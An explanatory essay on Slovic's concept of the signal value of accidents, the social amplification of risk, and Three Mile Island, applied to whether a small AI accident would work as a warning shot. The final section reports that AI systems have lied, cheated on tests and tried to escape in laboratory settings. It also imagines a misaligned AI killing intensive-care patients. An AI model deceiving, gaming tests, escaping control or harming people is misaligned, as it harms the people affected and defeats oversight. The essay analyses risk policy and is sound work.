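# Slovic's signal value of accidents and AI warning shots

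## What is the signal value of an accident, and how was it measured?

The signal value of an accident is the degree to which people take it to show that similar or worse accidents are likely. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed the idea in the early 1980s with Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, his colleagues at Decision Research. Their main example was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody outright but changed the nuclear industry. The idea bears on whether an accident that kills few people can change policy, and whether an AI accident would. People debating AI usually call such an event a "warning shot", though they disagree about what counts as one.

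### Deaths raised to a power

When Slovic and his colleagues took up the question of how to weigh large accidents against small ones, most proposals used a formula in which the harm to society from losing N lives in a single accident is N^α. The exponent α sets how much worse it is for deaths to happen all at once. Suppose a regulator can prevent either one accident that would kill 100 people or a hundred accidents that would kill one person each. If α is 1, the two options are worth the same. If α is 2, the large accident counts as 10,000 and the small ones count as 100 in total, so preventing the large one is worth a hundred times as much as preventing all the small ones. If α is 3, it is worth ten thousand times as much. The common view was that α is greater than 1.

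Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths (N), whatever the exponent, adequately models an accident's societal impact. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a book chapter from the same years, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein separate the personal impacts of a fatal accident (the pain and hardship of the victims and the people close to them) from its societal impacts (public distress and the political and economic turmoil that may follow). They borrowed the distinction from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. The death toll may well be a decent measure of the personal impacts, but they argued that it predicts the societal ones badly.

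The formula gives 0 for Three Mile Island, which killed no one, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. For an accident with one death, it gives 1 at every value of α. Changing the exponent therefore can't fix the formula for accidents this small, which are the ones at issue in the argument about warning shots.

For large accidents, the problem is that a tiny change in the exponent α can reverse a decision. Suppose a regulator must choose between two safety rules. Rule A saves 30 lives a year. Rule B prevents an accident that would kill 300 people and has a yearly probability of 0.09, so it saves 27 lives a year on average. If the deaths Rule A prevents would occur one at a time, Rule A is worth 30 and Rule B is worth 0.09 × 300^α. Anyone who sets α above about 1.02 must therefore prefer Rule B, even though it saves fewer lives. Safety budgets are limited, so, as Slovic and colleagues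 pointed out, giving extra weight to large accidents means accepting more risk from small ones.

### Dread and unknown risk

The three already had a way to look for a better variable than the death toll, called the psychometric paradigm. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the people exposed can control the risk and how well science understands it. Many of these ratings are correlated. Hazards rated as voluntary also tend to be rated as controllable and well known, and hazards that seem to threaten future generations also tend to seem capable of catastrophe. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such clusters, reduces the long list of qualities to a few dimensions that carry most of the same information.

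Two dimensions appeared repeatedly, among both laypeople and experts and across quite different sets of hazards. Dread risk combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfair distribution of the danger. Unknown risk is the degree to which a hazard is new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed, which plays little part in what follows. Nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Microwave ovens and water chlorination scored high on unknown risk but low on dread, while large dams and commercial aviation scored the reverse. Bicycles and power mowers scored low on both.

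A hazard's position on this map predicts a good deal about what laypeople think of it. The higher its dread, the riskier they judge it and the more they want it strictly regulated. Experts' ratings of risk instead follow expected deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. When laypeople are asked to estimate annual deaths, they give figures somewhat like the technical estimates, so ignorance of death rates explains at most part of the gap. Laypeople seem to mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths.

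The map includes both dread and unknown risk. An exponent above 1 in the formula N^α might capture part of dread, since it penalises many deaths at once, but nothing in the formula corresponds to unknown risk. Slovic and colleagues therefore guessed that the formula was missing the information that an accident provides. An accident can show that nobody understands a technology as well as they had thought, and so raise everyone's estimate of future trouble, regardless of how many people it killed.

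### Ten accidents and thirty hazards

To test the guess, they first asked 21 women (median age 37) to rate ten hypothetical accidents. Five came from familiar, well-understood processes. The other five were meant to suggest that some system of control had broken down and that the same thing might happen elsewhere.

| Low information | High information |
|---|---|
| Bus skids on ice and runs off the road (27 killed) | Partial meltdown in a nuclear reactor, with radiation released only inside the plant (1 killed) |
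| Dam collapses (40 killed) | Botulism in a well-known brand of food (2 killed) |
| Two jumbo jets collide on a runway (600 killed) | Steering fails in a new model of car (3 killed) |
| Hundred-year flood (2,700 killed) | Workers handling recombinant DNA contract a mysterious illness (10 killed) |
| Meteorite hits a stadium (4,000 killed) | Engine falls off a jet on take-off (300 killed) |

When a bus skids on ice, people learn that the stretch of road was dangerous that day, but nothing about other buses. They learn more from a car accident caused by a badly designed steering system, because every car of the same model has that design.

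The women rated how much they and society could learn from each accident about the danger of the activity. They also rated how much suffering it caused, how many people the media should make aware of it, how much effort and money should go into investigating it and preventing another, and how worried they would be over the next few days. Suffering ratings closely followed the number of deaths, while the other ratings followed how informative the accident was. The women worried more about accidents that suggested safety controls had broken down and that the same could happen elsewhere, and they wanted more publicity for these accidents and more effort to prevent another. Under the simplest version of the formula, with α at 1, the meteorite would be four thousand times as serious as the reactor accident.

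The design makes this reversal look cleaner than it is. Every low-information accident killed at least 27 people, and four of the five high-information ones killed ten or fewer. With so few accidents, and with the high-information ones mostly killing fewer people, a larger effect of information could easily mask a modest effect of deaths on worry. The ratings do show that a high death toll is not enough to make an accident alarming. They give weaker support to the stronger finding Slovic and colleagues report, that the number of deaths had no relation to worry or to the effort people wanted spent on prevention. In the meteorite case, people may have wanted little effort because they doubted that anyone could prevent another strike. The psychologists first reported the study in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, and it included a very similar reactor accident, so some of the women may have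 been rating what they remembered of the real one.

The second study avoids most of this by holding the death toll nearly fixed. In it, 78 university students considered accidents that killed one or two people, each involving one of 30 hazards from all four corners of the map. They rated how far such an accident "serves as a warning signal for society" by giving new information about the chance of similar or more destructive accidents. The psychologists called this rating signal potential. The students also rated how serious an accident with each hazard would be, assuming the same deaths and other damage for every hazard. The formula predicts almost no variation in seriousness, because it assigns 1 to one death and 2^α to two, whether the accident involved a bicycle or a reactor.

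The ratings varied a great deal, and a hazard's position on the map predicted its rating. Signal potential correlated .58 with dread and .71 with unknown risk, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. The best weighted combination of the two reached .92, so together they account for more than four fifths of the differences between hazards in average signal potential. A combined correlation of .92 is about what two unrelated dimensions would produce if each made its own contribution, because the squares of the separate correlations, .34 and .50, add up to .84, and the square root of .84 is .92. Unknown risk contributes somewhat more than dread, even though dread is what mainly drives ordinary judgments of risk. With only 30 hazards, however, the difference between .58 and .71 could be chance.

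Signal potential also correlated .94 with seriousness. This figure matters most for the theory because it links an accident's signal value to how seriously people take it, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. The same students gave both ratings for the same hazards, and someone who finds radioactive waste frightening may rate it high on any scale about accidents. The correlation could mean that people judge seriousness by signal value, or that the students did not separate the two questions.

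### Ripples, trains and car defects

Slovic and colleagues concluded from these results that analysts should stop using N^α in policy decisions. Instead, for any accident with high signal value, analysts should list the events that might follow and the consequences of those events, then assign a probability and a cost to each. They acknowledged that this might look unmanageable, but argued that even a rough attempt is better than a simple model known to be wrong.

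Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, brought the argument to a much wider scientific audience. The article is best known for comparing an accident to a stone dropped in a pond. The ripples spread from the victims to the company or agency responsible and, in extreme cases, to other companies and whole industries. The outer ripples represent the accident's higher-order impacts, such as stricter rules, lost sales, lawsuits, and distrust of everyone in the same business. A year later, Slovic and several co-authors developed a fuller account of how the ripples spread, called the social amplification of risk framework.

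"Railroads" is a single point on the map, but railway accidents differ enormously, and the three psychologists had wondered whether the same dimensions would sort accidents within one industry. The article also discusses two later studies, which suggested that they do. Among railway accidents, those of trains carrying hazardous chemicals had the highest signal potential, although people see railways in general as familiar and unthreatening. Among car defects, a fuel tank that ruptures in a rear-end collision stood apart. Slovic argued that a manufacturer that compared only the cost of the repair with the injuries it would prevent would badly underestimate the potential losses from lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Signal value depends on the kind of accident as well as the industry, which matters for any technology with a varied record of accidents.

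*Perception of risk* therefore recommends spending more on preventing high-signal accidents than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. At Three Mile Island, the indirect costs, such as tighter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world, far exceeded the cost of the damage and cleanup. If small accidents can have such large indirect costs, an analysis that counts only direct harm will lead to too little prevention.

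Signal value is defined by what people take an accident to show, and the advice overlooks that they may be wrong. If a small accident reveals that engineers misunderstand their own reactor, alarm is the correct response and extra spending on prevention improves safety. But if people have misread the accident, some of that money goes to avoiding a public reaction to a danger that never existed. A company may have good reason to pay in both cases, but they are quite different for a regulator, and the ratings can't be used to tell them apart.

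### What the ratings leave open

The samples were small and unrepresentative (21 women and 78 students), and every accident was imaginary. Slovic and colleagues said that surveys of the general population were clearly needed.

The correlations in the signal study come from each hazard's mean rating across all the students, so they describe differences between hazards, not necessarily differences between people. Slovic and colleagues checked this distinction for perceived risk, using 95 laypeople's ratings of 30 hazards. Across the hazards, average dread correlated .68 with average perceived risk. When they tested, for each hazard separately, whether individuals who dreaded it more also thought it riskier, the mean correlation was only .19 (.24 for nuclear power and .07 for bicycles). Part of the drop is statistical, because careless answers cancel out in an average but not in one person's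 ratings, and because there is little variation left to correlate if everybody dreads nuclear power. Another team deliberately surveyed people as different as Sierra Club members and nuclear engineers, and found many of the expected relationships among individuals. Still, Slovic and colleagues claimed only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals, and they had tested perceived risk, not signal potential. The .92 correlation is therefore not a forecast of how a particular voter or senator will react to a particular accident.

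With this method, researchers also choose which qualities people think about. When other researchers asked people open-ended questions about hazardous industrial sites, the respondents did not spontaneously express concern for future generations, though people reliably do so when a questionnaire asks about it. Asking students whether an accident is a warning signal may likewise prompt a thought they would not have had when reading about the accident in a newspaper.

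It is also unclear which accidents count as "similar". After the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, when someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller, fear seemed to spread to other over-the-counter drugs but not to foods, which would have been about as easy to tamper with. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky suggested that people's responses to new evidence about risk depend on which hazards they see as alike, and found that these judgments often disagree with the dread and unknown ratings. If that is right, the map can show how strong a signal will be without showing which other hazards people will come to fear.

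The largest gap in the two signal studies is that neither compared its ratings with what happened after the accidents. Slovic and his co-authors thought it likely that accidents with high signal value would draw heavy media attention and impose large costs on companies and industries, as Three Mile Island did. But neither study counted news stories, lawsuits, cancelled orders or new rules. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected at the time that psychometric work ignores the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Slovic and his colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question. They also listed groups that researchers should survey next, including journalists and legislators, who come between public perceptions and changes in the law.

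## How does a small accident lead to regulation, and does the record support the theory?

The signal studies covered only what individuals take an accident to mean. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to describe how journalists, campaigners, companies and officials then respond. Slovic was one of the eight authors, who admitted that their framework was not yet a developed theory.

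### From event to ripples

The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak from a waste dump or the publication of a study. Most people never experience the event themselves. They depend on signals that reach them through what Kasperson and colleagues called amplification stations, which include the scientists who assess the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups and friends. The people at each station pick out some signals, decide what they mean, attach values to them and send on a new message, which may be stronger or weaker than the one they received. The term "amplification" comes from communications theory, where it covers weakening as well as strengthening.

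Four attributes of the information about an accident affect whether public concern grows or fades. A high volume of coverage draws attention away from other hazards and reminds people of past failures, even when much of the coverage is reassuring. Dispute among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Dramatisation makes the event easier to remember. Symbolism adds associations that have little to do with the facts, as when people call a waste site a "dump".

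The public then responds through four mechanisms. People use mental shortcuts and their own values to decide which risks matter. They follow the groups they belong to, so a risk that becomes part of a political fight gets far more attention. They judge the event's signal value. They may also come to see a place or product as tainted and avoid it (stigmatisation). Signal value was the main replacement for the death toll in 1984, but it is now one of four mechanisms and no longer requires an accident. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of high-signal events include a regulator or company official resigning on grounds of conscience, which may lead people to conclude that managers are hiding something.

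These responses lead to the higher-order impacts, and the ripples spread as other groups react to those impacts. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French cheesemakers at first welcomed their rivals' trouble. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it.

The same process can also reduce public concern about a hazard, which is called attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas), smoking and driving without a seat belt, which kill many people but worried few at the time. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody could cope with reacting to every hazard, but it also hinders protective measures that would save lives. Attenuation can begin with the risk assessors. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on the pesticide EDB in food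 and groundwater, although its staff knew that leaded petrol was another significant source, so the public heard about contaminated food and water but not about EDB in the air.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it, and the operators had no gauge for the water level around the core. Another reading led them to fear that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the 2 million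 people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

The accident is close to a pure case of signal value because it did almost no harm to anyone's health but showed that trained operators could misunderstand what their reactor was doing.

All four attributes were present as well. The accident took up about 40% of the evening television news in the first week. The plant's owner ruled out a meltdown, but the NRC soon said one was possible. Reporters relayed a warning that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. In a *New York Times* poll, 36% of respondents thought the accident could end in a mushroom cloud. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had opened less than two weeks before. The film's timing was a coincidence that ratings of how much people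 dread reactors could not have accounted for.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Just afterwards, each side had about 45%. The apparent size of the shift depends a good deal on the question. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 poll with only 48% in favour and 31% against, and another in which 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and just as many said it had made no difference. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, an article in *Resources* magazine, reports that supporters still outnumbered opponents after the accident. It reviews more than 40 polls and finds that opposition had already been growing during the 1970s.

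The Three Mile Island accident moved American opinion against nuclear power quickly, by perhaps 15 points, but it did not turn most of the country against it on its own. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* describes a polling series by the sociologist Eugene Rosa in which opinion was evenly divided after the accident and opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s. According to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a large majority came to oppose nuclear power only after Chernobyl in 1986. That majority did not last, and Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, found 77% of Americans in favour.

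The reaction abroad is better evidence for the framework. *The Accident Heard Around the World*, published in *Resources*, compared polls from before and after the accident in five other countries. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, fell in France, though 76% of people there regarded the accident as serious. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different wording and came at different intervals. But the accident was the same everywhere, so a theory based only on the accident, or only on how frightening reactors are, would have trouble explaining why the French took it seriously but did not become more opposed.

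The federal government responded quickly. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979 and found many practices at the NRC and in the industry inadequate. The NRC then required better operator training and control-room instruments, emergency drills, and at least two inspectors at every plant. The commission also urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the accident to police themselves. They had good reason to, because one company's mistake had damaged all of them.

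An accident that killed nobody did lead to substantial regulation within months. It is less clear how much safer the reforms made reactors, because the NRC was judging its own work when it assessed them confidently. Not all of the reforms were new. Officials had authorised the resident inspectors in 1977, so the accident enlarged an existing programme.

### An industry already in decline

People often credit the accident with a much larger effect, the end of nuclear construction in the United States. Hultman and Koomey (2013) object in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Official figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* support their claim.

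| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1973 | 124 | 7 |
| 1974–1978 | 41 | 46 |
| 1979–1983 | 0 | 54 |
| 1984–1988 | 0 | 13 |

Of the 41 orders in the second row, 28 came in 1974. Utilities ordered just 13 reactors in the four years before the accident, so there was very little ordering left for the accident to stop.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a longer 2011 post by the same two researchers, explains the collapse. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities had ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which badly hurt anyone halfway through building a reactor.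 Builders had also started many plants with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, without any comparable accident.

In the table, cancellations rose only from 46 to 54 after the accident, but far fewer reactors were left to cancel. Utilities cancelled 23% of the roughly 200 reactors that were on order at some point in the five years to the end of 1978. In the next five years, they cancelled 43% of the 125 that were still on order without a full-power licence at the end of 1978. An unfinished reactor's chance of cancellation therefore nearly doubled. Stricter rules and public hostility could explain that, but so could the interest rates, and we can't separate these causes using the totals alone. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, and argue only that the other causes,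 taken together, mattered more for new orders.

In a working paper, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) claim the opposite, that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had ordered years earlier.

The nuclear industry has estimated the total cost of Three Mile Island at $500 billion. Cleaning up one reactor can account for only a small part of that, so the figure depends on how much of the industry's wider trouble one blames on the accident. If the economic explanation is right, the accident's indirect costs were much lower.

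### Accidents that changed little

A fair test also has to include small accidents that few people remember. In 1961 an explosion at SL-1, an experimental army reactor in Idaho, killed three operators. In 1966 part of the core melted at Fermi 1, a commercial reactor near Detroit, and nobody was hurt. The Fermi 1 accident was fairly similar to Three Mile Island, yet utilities ordered 29 reactors the following year, up from 20. In 1975 a fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Koomey and Hultman count it among the events that wore down the industry's credibility, but it produced a much weaker reaction than Three Mile Island did in 1979.

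Slovic's team itself raised the case of the Ginna reactor in New York State, where a steam generator tube burst in January 1982 and some radioactive steam escaped. By then most Americans had heard of reactor accidents and many feared them, but the public response was small.

Signal value plausibly depends on what people already believe. The accident at Ginna came after Three Mile Island, so it told people little that was new, and the operators brought the reactor under control. But this makes Fermi 1 harder to explain, because a partial meltdown near a large city in 1966 should have been very surprising.

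The main changes by 1979 were outside the reactor. There was an organised anti-nuclear movement, with allies among environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons, and journalists were already covering the subject. Political scientists would look there first for an explanation. Thomas Birkland defines what they call focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. The suggestion of greater harm is close to signal value. But in Birkland's account such an event mainly creates an opportunity, which organised groups have to use to push their issue up the agenda, or to keep it down if they prefer things as they are.

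The European record fits this reading. West German opinion hardly changed after Three Mile Island, but the anti-nuclear movement there allied with the new Green Party and went on to stop new construction. French campaigners had no such ally, and France kept building. A strong public reaction may help change policy, but Germany's experience suggests that it isn't always the main cause.

### A test on 108 events

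Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, tested the social amplification framework on 108 events, nearly all in North America between 1976 and 1987. They chose the events from the *New York Times* index to cover several kinds of hazard. Three experts rated the physical damage. The researchers counted the follow-up news stories and recorded how long they continued. Students at the University of Oregon read a brief version of each story, then rated how far the event implied incompetent management, how much risk other people faced from similar events in future, and how worried and politically active it would make them. A panel of 12 experts judged each event's political and economic impact.

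Burns and colleagues then fitted a model in which each factor can affect later ones. Public response had the largest effect on societal impact. An event one standard deviation higher in public response was, on average, half a standard deviation higher in impact, compared with .32 standard deviations for media coverage and .08 for casualties. Together with property damage, these factors explained 62% of the variation in impact. Casualties had no detectable direct effect on public response. The students said they would do little about a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people, and a great deal about a cancer-causing pesticide in pancake mix.

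Burns and colleagues measured risk signal by perceived incompetence and future risk, which affected impact only through public response. A variable's total effect on impact is found by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results. Future risk has an effect of .24 on public response, which has an effect of .50 on impact, so the total effect of future risk is .12. The total is .23 for perceived incompetence and .17 for casualties, including their effect through the news. Burns and colleagues concluded that judgments of competence matter more than the number of casualties.

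That conclusion is fragile. They repeated the study with new students and a new panel, and estimated each version by a second statistical method, partial least squares. They published the coefficients for all four, and the same arithmetic gives these totals:

| Sample and method | Casualties | Perceived incompetence | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, main method | .17 | .23 | .12 |
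| Second sample, main method | .30 | .30 | .17 |
| First sample, partial least squares | .32 | .21 | .13 |
| Second sample, partial least squares | .43 | .24 | .17 |

Incompetence has a clearly larger effect than casualties in only one row. Future risk, the rating closest to Slovic's definition of signal value, has a smaller effect than casualties in all four. Both ratings are parts of risk signal, so their joint effect is larger than either alone. The study supports the claim that signals matter, but it gives no good reason to think that deaths don't. Most of the 108 events had few or no casualties, which makes any effect of casualties harder to detect.

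Burns and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their measures. They used what students said they would do in place of data on what the public did, and a panel's opinion in place of data on actual costs and laws. Because the students saw only a short summary, the study could not test whether heavy coverage makes people more afraid, which is central to the framework. Renn, Burns and others had published a similar analysis of 128 events in 1992, but it is not independent confirmation because it came from the same research programme and reports nearly identical correlations.

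In one case, the Tylenol poisonings, a study of share prices cited by Burns and colleagues measured the ripple effects directly. It found that shareholders in Johnson & Johnson, the drug's maker, lost about $2.1 billion, while shareholders in other companies that sold over-the-counter drugs lost about $4.1 billion, nearly two thirds of the total.

### Can the framework predict a response?

Critics have complained that calling a response "amplified" assumes a true level of risk that the public has exaggerated. Kasperson and colleagues denied this, writing that there is no true risk that society then distorts. But they also called radon an attenuated risk, which makes sense only if it deserves more concern than it gets. In practice they used the experts' estimate as the baseline. That works well enough for radon, which, according to one news story in the 108-event study, causes 5,000 to 20,000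 American lung cancer deaths a year. For a new technology such as AI, experts may have no agreed estimate, and then nobody can say whether a strong reaction is amplification or good sense.

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected to the framework's ratings, arguing that dread and unknown risk explain only a modest share of the differences between individuals, much as the weak individual correlations for perceived risk had suggested. Defenders can answer that averages are what matter for predicting which accidents will alarm a country. That is fair for public opinion as a whole, but it helps less with regulation, where a few legislators or one committed group can decide the outcome.

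The most damaging complaint is that the framework explains every response after the fact. If a small accident causes an uproar, the stations amplified the signal, and if nobody notices, they attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular public reactions. But some of their claims can be tested. They expected heavy coverage and visible disputes among experts to strengthen a response, and a researcher could record both in the first week after an accident, before anyone knows whether new rules will follow. The 108-event study did not do this, since its news counts covered the whole life of each story. Political attention may keep a story in the news longer, so some of the coverage that seems to explain an event's political impact may be a result of it.

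## Would an AI accident with few casualties be taken as a warning?

Some writers on AI call any incident that reveals a larger danger a warning shot, whether or not anyone pays attention to it. An example would be an AI system that visibly works against its developers and does limited damage before they stop it. Others count an event only if it changes minds. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, quotes a definition of this kind, in which a warning shot is a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under this definition, warning shots always reduce existential risk, and a disaster that everyone ignored does not count as one.

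The same page defines a "warning sign" as any event that increases concern about an existential risk, whether or not it does great harm. It defines a "fire alarm" as something that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable.

People who define a warning shot by its effect also disagree about how large the effect must be. Under one proposal, half of current sceptics must change their minds. Critics replied that almost no event would meet that threshold, except perhaps an asteroid that astronomers had to deflect. If the threshold is a tenth of sceptics, an AI system caught embezzling money might be enough, and several minor incidents could add up to one warning.

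Signal value is a matter of perception, so it is separate from both what an accident actually reveals and what governments do in response. An accident can reveal a serious danger that nobody notices, or alarm a whole country without leading to a law. Defining a warning shot by what it reveals is more useful, because we can then ask how often warning shots go unnoticed or cause alarm without leading to a law.

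Hardly anyone in this debate uses Slovic's concept. AI Impacts and *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both make some of the same arguments as Slovic, but neither cites the concept. The researchers who do cite Slovic mostly measure how people rate AI in general, not how they would react to an accident. Slovic seems to have said little or nothing about AI accidents. Slovic (2025) lists selected publications since 2021, including work on vaccination and nuclear brinkmanship, but no title mentions AI. The closest is a 2022 chapter about acting on early warnings of atrocities.

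### Where AI falls on the map

No study seems to have asked people to rate AI accidents for signal potential, as students rated 30 hazards in 1984, so the evidence is indirect.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on nine of the traditional qualities. Two dimensions again accounted for almost 80% of the variation, and one that resembles dread accounted for most of that. Some ratings that should belong to unknown risk, such as how new a hazard is, correlated with the dread-like dimension at least as strongly as with the other.

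This makes it hard to estimate AI's signal value from the old map. Dread and unknown risk together predicted signal potential so well in 1984 because they were almost unrelated. If hazards that seem new tend to be dreaded too, the second rating adds much less to the prediction.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports a similar problem in American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines. Fatal consequences and catastrophic impact still belonged to the dread dimension, but for two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension.

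Lack of control is the part of dread best supported by evidence about AI. In September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that in several large surveys, American adults feared that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, while AI experts were far more optimistic. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans were most concerned about unintended consequences, which are closer to unknown risk than to dread. Their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more of them were using AI.

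*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) used a larger sample, with 1,110 members of the public and 119 AI experts rating 71 scenarios. It builds on the psychometric paradigm but measured risk, benefit and value, so its results can't be used to place AI on Slovic's two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. AI probably scores high on unknown risk and on lack of control, which is one component of dread, but there is no good figure for its overall dread.

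There is also some evidence that people worry more about concrete harms from AI than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, participants worried more about present harms such as job loss and discrimination than about threats to humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk least. These are reactions to text, and an actual accident might have a different effect. But an accident that hurts children or puts people out of work may well alarm the public more than one that suggests a risk of extinction.

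### Reasons to expect a strong response

The optimistic case relies heavily on Three Mile Island. One analyst who studied the accident in 2022 for lessons about AI was 95% confident that a warning shot can move the public quickly and strongly, and 90% confident that earlier discussion, media coverage and attitudes to the people responsible matter more than the size of the accident. The analyst also thought it 85% likely that campaigns do much better as part of a broad coalition, and 80% likely that the resulting laws will be ineffective by default.

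The analyst admitted that one case is weak evidence and that the percentages were based more on prior beliefs than on Three Mile Island. This is a bigger problem for some of the percentages than for others. A single case can show that the public is capable of reacting strongly, but showing that an accident's size matters less than its coverage requires comparing many accidents, and the study of 108 events gave no good reason to dismiss casualties. The 80% figure also makes the other percentages less reassuring, since public alarm does little good if legislators don't know what to require.

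Another argument, from 2026, is that after an incident campaigners can ask governments to respond to something that has happened, instead of asking them to restrict a profitable technology because of something that might. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that much stronger regulation will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, so at least one important opponent of early rules might be open to such a request.

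The argument fits the signal concept well, because an accident with high signal value is evidence about later accidents, which anticipatory rules are meant to prevent. It also gives researchers who believe the danger is enormous a reason to exaggerate weak evidence, or even to stage an incident. If the public finds out, people will take the next real warning less seriously.

### Reasons to expect confusion

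Campaigners for a pause in AI development have argued that nobody should count on an AI accident to serve as a warning shot, even if it kills thousands of people. For example, a misaligned AI system that runs intensive-care equipment might kill patients because it decides they would be better off dead. One hospital might report a power cut, another might blame a faulty software update, and a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some commentators would be discussing end-of-life care instead. On this view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it at once and can see what to do next.

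The signal studies did not test whether people would identify an accident's cause, because the women and students in them read descriptions that stated it. In a real accident, people have to work out the cause, often while companies and lawyers offer competing accounts. An accident has no signal value for AI if nobody connects it with AI.

Surprising accidents can be the most informative even if people need some prior understanding to learn from them. Suppose an incident is four times as likely to occur if advanced AI is dangerous as it is if AI is safe. By Bayes' rule, seeing it should multiply a person's odds that AI is dangerous by four. Someone who started at 1% moves to about 4%, someone at 40% moves to about 73%, and someone at 95% moves to about 99%. The incident has by far the largest effect on people who already took the danger seriously but were undecided. Fermi 1 partly melted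 before most Americans had thought about reactor accidents, and Ginna leaked after they had made up their minds. This may be why neither caused much alarm, though it's easy to fit an explanation to two cases after the fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the warnings will be clear enough to persuade anyone. In their supplement, they point out that AI systems have already lied, cheated on tests and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and that most people were unconcerned. Each case could be explained away, for example because the setting was contrived. They don't expect the evidence to grow smoothly with the danger, since an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) won't destroy a tenth of the planet. A superintelligent system would not fail clumsily and give people another chance, so any warning must come from a much weaker one.

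People may draw the wrong lesson from such an accident. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could blame the user, or say that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and needs to be smarter. This is consistent with the signal concept, which doesn't specify which accidents people count as similar.

### Does it take an accident?

Some people who want AI regulation think waiting for a disaster is both grim and unnecessary. They argue that comparisons with oil spills or air crashes are misleading because politicians could survive those, whereas a single AI accident could kill everyone, including politicians. They say leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war, and they note that governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

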